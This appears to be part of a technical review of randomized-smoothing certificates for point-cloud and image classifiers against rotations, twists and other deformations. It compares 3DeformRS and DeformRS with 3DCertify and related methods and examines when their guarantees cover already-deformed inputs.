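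PointNet does best on ScanObjectNN against Gaussian noise, the deformation that moves each point separately. Pérez and colleagues don't explain this result, but later measurements are consistent with it. Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, measured how much noise changes a network's internal representation of an object and found a smaller change for PointNet than for PointNet++ on all five of their datasets. Networks designed to ignore rotation were among the most sensitive to noise on four of the five, so robustness to rotation and robustness to noise seem to be largely separate properties.

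### Training on deformed objects

To directly test the effect of training, Pérez and colleagues trained PointNet++ and DGCNN with each of four deformations: z-rotation, rotation about all three axes, translation and twisting. They certified the networks against the same four. Training on a deformation greatly increased certified accuracy against it, and training on most of the deformations also helped against others. Training with twists, for example, made the networks more robust to rotation. A twist turns each horizontal slice of an object by a different angle, so the training data contained parts of objects in many orientations.

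This robustness came with almost no loss of accuracy on undeformed objects. PointNet++'s accuracy changed by −0.4 to +0.2 percentage points, and DGCNN's by −0.2 to +1.3.

The transfer has limits, as PointNet's low rank on combined rotations suggests. Chowdhury and colleagues trained ten networks with rotated, noisy and partly hidden objects, adding a penalty when an altered object's representation differed from the original's. They measured accuracy on 15 kinds of corruption that other researchers had designed. Accuracy rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points for hidden parts and 13.4 for simulated lidar scans, but they found gains only in the families of corruption that the training had targeted. Twisting and z-rotation turn points about the same axis, so transfer between them fits this pattern. These results are measured accuracies rather than certificates, but they suggest that designers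 should train on every kind of deformation they expect.

### Comparison with 3DCertify

Given a network, an object and a range of angles, 3DCertify bounds each point's coordinates with linear functions of the angle, then propagates these bounds through the network. A failed proof does not show that the network is vulnerable, because the bounds may be too loose.

Much of the looseness comes from the layer in PointNet that takes the largest value of each feature over all points. Linear bounds on a maximum get looser as the number of inputs grows. Lorenz and colleagues devised tighter bounds that handle up to ten inputs at a time, but 3DCertify still certified fewer objects as the number of points per cloud grew. 3DeformRS avoids this problem because it needs only the network's predictions. The next table gives the percentage of correctly classified objects that each method certified against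 z-rotations of up to 3°, using the same PointNet weights.

| Points per object | 3DCertify | 3DeformRS |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 97.5 | 98.8 |
| 64 | 93.5 | 97.8 |
| 256 | 66.7 | 100 |
| 1,024 | 37.1 | 100 |

The sample had only 100 objects, so each object accounts for about one percentage point. The gap at 64 points is about four objects, while the gap at 1,024 points is far too large to be due to chance. Chu, Li and Li (2022), in *TPC*, compared their own smoothing method with 3DCertify and counted misclassified objects as failures, which lowered the 37.1% to 32.3%. They call 3DCertify "DeepG3D", after one of its two ways of bounding the coordinates.

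These 3DCertify scores come from certifying the whole range from −3° to 3° in one step. Lorenz and colleagues also split ranges into smaller pieces and prove each one separately, which gives tighter bounds. With 2° pieces, they certified 95.7% of 64-point objects against rotations of up to 60°. Pérez and colleagues ran this version at 3° and got 99%, slightly above their own method's 97.8%. Splitting might therefore narrow the gap at 1,024 points too, but neither team reports testing this.

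The network's training also matters, since bound propagation can handle large clouds when the network is trained for certification, though with lower accuracy. Lorenz and colleagues trained a PointNet this way on clouds of 2,048 points. They certified 94.9% of objects against changes of up to 0.01 in every coordinate, but the network's accuracy was only 77.4%.

3DeformRS has a clearer advantage in the range of networks it can handle. Lorenz and colleagues certified only PointNet, and they left out its T-Nets, the small subnetworks that realign the input, because their method's bounds are too loose when T-Nets are included. Smoothing has no such restriction, so 3DeformRS could also study PointNet++, DGCNN and CurveNet.

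### Running times and the abstract's "3×" and "20×"

On 64-point clouds, Pérez and colleagues report that 3DCertify took about 13,000 seconds for a rotation of 1° and 89,000 seconds for 10°, presumably for the whole sample of 100 objects. Larger angles take longer because 3DCertify has more pieces to prove. The main text gives these times for z-rotation, but the appendix lists them under x-rotation, and its only z-rotation time is 32,832 seconds for 3°. On the same processor, 3DeformRS took about 40 seconds per noise level, whatever the angle. It took about 7 seconds on a graphics processor, which 3DCertify's code cannot use.

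According to the abstract, 3DeformRS gives a certificate "3× larger" and "20× faster" for a 3° z-rotation of 1,024-point clouds. The "3× larger" figure compares the percentages of objects certified, 100% and 37.1% (a ratio of 2.7), not the sizes of the certified radii.

The second figure does not match the case described. Pérez and colleagues got 22 by dividing the 89,000 seconds 3DCertify took for a 10° rotation of 64-point clouds by the 4,000 seconds 3DeformRS would take with 100 noise levels. They report no times for 1,024 points. For the 3° z-rotation of 64-point clouds, the same calculation gives a factor of about 8. However, they call 100 noise levels "arguably an unnecessary amount" and used at most 18 in the comparison. Eighteen levels take 12 minutes, which makes 3DeformRS about 46 times as fast as 3DCertify at 3°. It also produces a whole curve of certified accuracy, whereas 3DCertify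 checks one range of angles per run.

Full test sets and larger networks take much longer. In the instructions for their code, Pérez and colleagues use 20 noise levels to draw one curve for PointNet++ on ScanObjectNN, and estimate 30 minutes to 2 hours per noise level. That comes to 10 to 40 hours for one network and one deformation.

### Limits that the team states

Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that their method's randomness may raise concerns when it is compared with exact verification. They tested failure probabilities from 0.01 down to 0.00001 for rotations about all three axes, and the ACR stayed at about 0.22. This is expected for uniform noise, because the largest certifiable radius falls only from 99% to 98% of λ over this range.

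Pérez and colleagues also note that they studied only deformations of the input. Earlier work had certified point-cloud networks against added and deleted points, which 3DeformRS does not cover. The code includes squeezing and stretching, but they left both out of the paper because the certified radii were too hard to interpret. To get larger certificates, they suggest training methods designed for smoothing, such as MACER.

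## What the certificates guarantee about a deformed input

DeformRS deforms its input at random before each vote. If an attacker submits a photograph they have already rotated, DeformRS rotates it again. Corollary 1 describes a slightly different procedure, in which DeformRS has the original photograph and shifts the center of the distribution it draws random angles from. For some deformations, the two procedures produce identical images, so the certificate also covers the photograph that the attacker rotated. For others, the images differ, and the certified radius guarantees nothing about the classifier's answer on a deformed input.

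### Two votes that can differ

Let D_φ(x) be the input x after a deformation with parameters φ. The attacker chooses parameters ξ, the program draws noise ε, and f is the base classifier. There are two averages to compare:

- The re-centered vote, E[f(D_{ξ+ε}(x))], deforms the original input once, by the attacker's parameters plus the noise.
- The vote on the deformed input, E[f(D_ε(D_ξ(x)))], starts from the attacker's finished result and deforms it again.

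Corollary 1 proves that the re-centered vote has the same winner as the vote on the original input, as long as ξ is within the certified radius. To extend this to the vote on the deformed input, we need

D_ε(D_ξ(x)) = D_{ξ+ε}(x),

which means that the deformation must be additive.

This follows from the definitions in DeformRS, and two other teams include this equation as a condition in their own theorems. Fischer and colleagues prove their radius only for transformations that satisfy it, and call the method a heuristic for the rest. Chu and colleagues classify point-cloud deformations by whether they satisfy it.

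Suppose, as an extreme case, that a base classifier labels every image correctly after one resampling but incorrectly after two, because the second adds more blur. Every re-centered vote is then unanimous, and the radius is close to its maximum. But the vote gives the wrong label for any image that the attacker has resampled, however small the rotation.

The distinction arises only because smoothing applies a deformation of its own. A network without smoothing simply computes f(D_ξ(x)).

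### Images: resampling, lost borders and scale factors

Even a shift is not additive on a pixel grid. Shifting the pixel row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 by half a pixel with bilinear interpolation gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and a second half-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. A single whole-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The difference between the two-step and single-shift results is the interpolation error, which has an ℓ2 norm of about 0.61 in this example.

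Rotation has the same problem, and it also moves the corners of the image out of the frame. Rotating by 10° and then by −10° returns a blurred image with damaged corners, whereas the re-centered vote uses the original. DeformRS-VF has this problem too, because it also resamples an image that the attacker has already resampled.

For successive scalings, even the parameters do not add. DeformRS adds noise to α − 1, where α is the scale factor, but scale factors multiply. Scaling by 1.2 twice gives a factor of 1.44, while adding the parameters (0.2 + 0.2) gives a factor of 1.40.

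This mismatch does not invalidate the certificate. With λ = 0.5, the vote on the original image uses scale factors from 0.5 to 1.5. After the attacker scales the image by 1.2, the combined factors run from 0.6 to 1.8, while the re-centered vote uses 0.7 to 1.7. The ends of the range therefore move by 0.1 and 0.3 instead of 0.2 each. Class A can lose at most the votes from the part of the range that drops out, and a rival can gain at most the votes from the part that comes in. The lengths of these two parts add up to 0.4 in both cases. The two sums also match for any other scale factor within the radius, so the scaling certificate would carry over if resampling were exact and no part of the picture left the frame.

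### How often the radius fails in practice

Fischer and colleagues tested the radius on networks without any special training. They smoothed the networks with Gaussian noise on the angle and computed each radius as if rotations were additive. They then rotated the images by random angles within the radius. For 14 of 30 CIFAR-10 images, they found a rotation that changed the answer. Masking the corners and retraining the network reduced this to 10. The failures disappeared when they replaced the two successive rotations with a single rotation by the sum of the angles, which gives the re-centered vote.

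Failures were rare on the other datasets. The team found one among 30 ImageNet photographs, one among 30 pictures of clothing, and none among 30 MNIST digits or 30 traffic signs. These counts are minimums, because a random search can miss failures. DeformRS might do better on CIFAR-10, since its networks train on rotated images. Alfarra and colleagues report no errors on their sample images from inside the certified region, but a few chosen examples can't establish a failure rate.

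Smoothing can still be a good defence where the proof does not apply. In another experiment, Fischer and colleagues attacked each image with the worst of 100 random rotations of up to 30°. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 91% to 26%, but the smoothed version was still 85% accurate. On ImageNet, the smoothed network's accuracy stayed at 76%, while the ordinary one's fell to 56%.

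### Point clouds: half of the deformations are additive

Point clouds need no resampling, so only the geometry matters. The next table covers the ten deformations in the 3DeformRS study.

| Deformation | Effect of two steps in a row | Additive? |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The shifts add | Yes |
| Gaussian noise on every point | The displacements add | Yes |
| Rotation about z | The angles add | Yes |
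| Shearing along z | Heights stay fixed, so the shears add | Yes |
| Twisting about z | Heights stay fixed, so each slice's angles add | Yes |
| Tapering along z | The factor (1 + sz)(1 + tz) contains an extra stz² | No |
| Rotation about x and z | The result depends on the order | No |
| Rotation about x, y and z | The result depends on the order | No |
| Affine map | Multiplying the matrices adds an extra product | No |
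| Affine map without translation | Multiplying the matrices adds an extra product | No |

The order of rotations affects the result. A quarter turn about z followed by one about x moves the point (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1), but the opposite order moves it to (0, 1, 0). If an attacker turns an object about z, the program applies its random tilt about x after that turn, whereas in the re-centered vote the tilt comes first.

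Pérez and colleagues write that their parametric certification is "equivalent to input certification", because point-cloud networks use only the locations of the points. To show this, they consider the case where the parameters are the displacements of each point. The equivalence holds in that case because the deformation is additive. But in a taper or a rotation, each point's displacement depends on its location, which the attacker has already changed, so the equivalence holds for five of the ten deformations. This does not affect their comparison with 3DCertify, because its main results concern rotation about z.

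### How much radius a linear map loses

Chu and colleagues worked out a corrected radius for linear maps, which are affine maps without translation. Let A be the attacker's 3 × 3 matrix and E the random one, so that each point p becomes

(I + E)(I + A)p = (I + A + E + EA)p.

The re-centered vote would use I + A + E. The extra term EA changes the shape of the noise, stretching it in some directions and shrinking it in others. In the worst direction, the noise shrinks to 1 − ‖A‖ times its original size, where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The Gaussian radius is proportional to the size of the noise. If the usual formula gives r, the attack must now satisfy ‖A‖ ≤ (1 − ‖A‖)r, or equivalently

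‖A‖ ≤ r/(1 + r).

A radius of 0.1 shrinks to 0.091, and a radius of 0.5 shrinks to 0.33. The corrected radius never reaches 1, however large r is, because a matrix of norm 1 can flatten an object completely, and no linear map applied afterwards can restore its depth.

The reshaped noise may also give class A a smaller share of the vote than the measured p_A, so r has to be calculated from a lower value. Chu and colleagues bound this value with chi-squared distributions, which describe the squared length of Gaussian noise. They take the lowest result from four cases, depending on how many directions the attack stretches or shrinks.

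If σ = 0.14 and p_A = 0.9, Corollary 1 gives a radius of 0.18. For an attack of size 0.1, the bound on the vote falls to about 0.78, which makes r about 0.11 and the corrected radius about 0.10. Most of the reduction in radius comes from the lower vote. With this rule, Chu and colleagues certified 74.0% of objects against linear maps of size 0.1 and 59.9% at size 0.2, using a PointNet with 64 points per object.

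### The DeformRS team's position

In their appendix, Alfarra and colleagues call their guarantee "a more relaxed version of certification" than one that covers the deformed inputs themselves. They argue that it is useful for simulators and generative models, where an adversary has access to the deformation parameters.

This defence works if the program can add its noise before the software renders the image. If an adversary chooses an object's pose in a simulator, for example, the program can add random angles to that pose and render each copy once, which is exactly the re-centered vote. A robot that randomly tilts its own camera could do something similar. But if the adversary supplies a finished picture, the program can only deform it again. The same is usually true in the examples that motivate the paper, such as a self-driving car whose camera moves by accident.

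The difference also affects comparisons with other methods. Alfarra and colleagues call the methods of Balunović, Fischer and Li and their colleagues "not directly comparable" because those methods assume a different kind of attack. They still list all the scores in the same tables and say DeformRS outperforms its best competitor. They consider only the method of Mohapatra and colleagues directly comparable, since it also limits the attacker to changing parameters. But that method certifies a network without smoothing, so there is no second deformation and its certificates cover the deformed image too. DeformRS's lead on CIFAR-10 therefore comes partly from better performance and partly from an easier guarantee, and it isn't possible to tell from the published scores how much each contributes.

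### Certificates that cover the deformed input

Fischer and colleagues keep the noise on the angle but add a second layer of smoothing. They first bound the distance, in pixel values, between an image rotated in two steps and the same image rotated once by the sum of the two angles. They then smooth the base classifier with ordinary pixel noise so that its label can't change within that distance. This inner classifier therefore gives both images the same label, which makes the radius for the angle valid again.

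The method requires a lot of computation because every random rotation needs its own vote. On CIFAR-10, one setting used 50 rotations with 15,000 noisy copies each, or 750,000 copies per image. The network must also tolerate pixel noise, which limits its accuracy. Fischer and colleagues therefore mask the borders and blur each image slightly to reduce the error the inner classifier must handle.

They offer three defences. The simplest, which failed on 14 CIFAR-10 images, ignores the interpolation error. Another estimates the error from training images, so its bound holds for most new images but not necessarily all. It certified 85% of MNIST images against rotations of up to 30°, but only 28% of CIFAR-10 images against rotations of up to 10°. For ImageNet, the team estimated the largest error from ten random rotations per image, so those certificates formally cover only random attacks.

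The third defence bounds the error for the particular image that the classifier receives, using the received pixels to limit what the original pixels could have been. This matters in deployment, where the user has the deformed image but not the original. For 81% of MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10°, it certified that the classifier would have given the original the same label. It does not yet work on large photographs. On ImageNet, the error bound was around 40, while a manageable value would be at most 2.

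Li and colleagues avoid the double rotation by adding noise only to the pixels. The certificate at each sampled angle covers a small region around the rotated image, and together these regions include the rotations between the sampled angles. On CIFAR-10, Alfarra and colleagues measured 462 seconds for this rotation certificate and 12 seconds for their own. For scaling, the times were 943 and 12 seconds. For translation, they were only 27 and 9 seconds, probably because Li and colleagues can treat shifts as additive and don't need to sample them.

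Chu and colleagues apply the same idea to point clouds. For additive deformations, they add noise to the parameters and use the usual Gaussian radius, as 3DeformRS does with Gaussian noise. For tapering and rotation about any axis, they add noise to the coordinates and sample the deformations instead.

For tapering, the range from −R to R is divided into M equal steps. For a cloud of N points inside a sphere of radius 1, the certified distance at each sampled taper must be at least R√N/(2M). With 64 points, R = 0.2 and 100 steps, the minimum is 0.008. This minimum grows with the number of points, so larger clouds need more steps or larger certificates.

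General rotations require more computation to certify because the samples must cover every axis as well as every angle. Multiplying the sampling density by ten requires about a thousand times as many samples. Chu and colleagues certified 78.5% of objects against all rotations of up to 5°, 69.2% at 10° and 55.5% at 15°, but 81.3% against any rotation about z. They also prove that three successive rotations about the coordinate axes, each of up to 5°, always equal a single rotation of at most 10°, so the 69.2% covers those combinations too.

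### Smoothed classifiers and ordinary networks

These smoothing certificates concern the smoothed classifier. They do not show that a single run of the base network would give the same answer, so a user who wants the guarantee has to run the vote for every prediction. In Fischer and colleagues' tests with 1,000 random rotations, one ImageNet prediction took more than five seconds.

Deterministic methods prove that the network's own prediction stays the same, so they need no vote and cover the deformed image directly. They are the better choice for a small network in a safety-critical system, but they remain harder to scale than smoothing. Smoothing is easier to apply to a large network, provided that the deformation is additive or the method corrects for the fact that it isn't.

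Neither kind of proof shows that the label is correct. Chu and colleagues report both the share of objects whose label is guaranteed to stay the same and the share whose guaranteed label is also correct. For twists of up to 20°, every object in their sample was guaranteed to keep its label, but only 83.8% had the correct one, so the rest were guaranteed to keep a wrong label.
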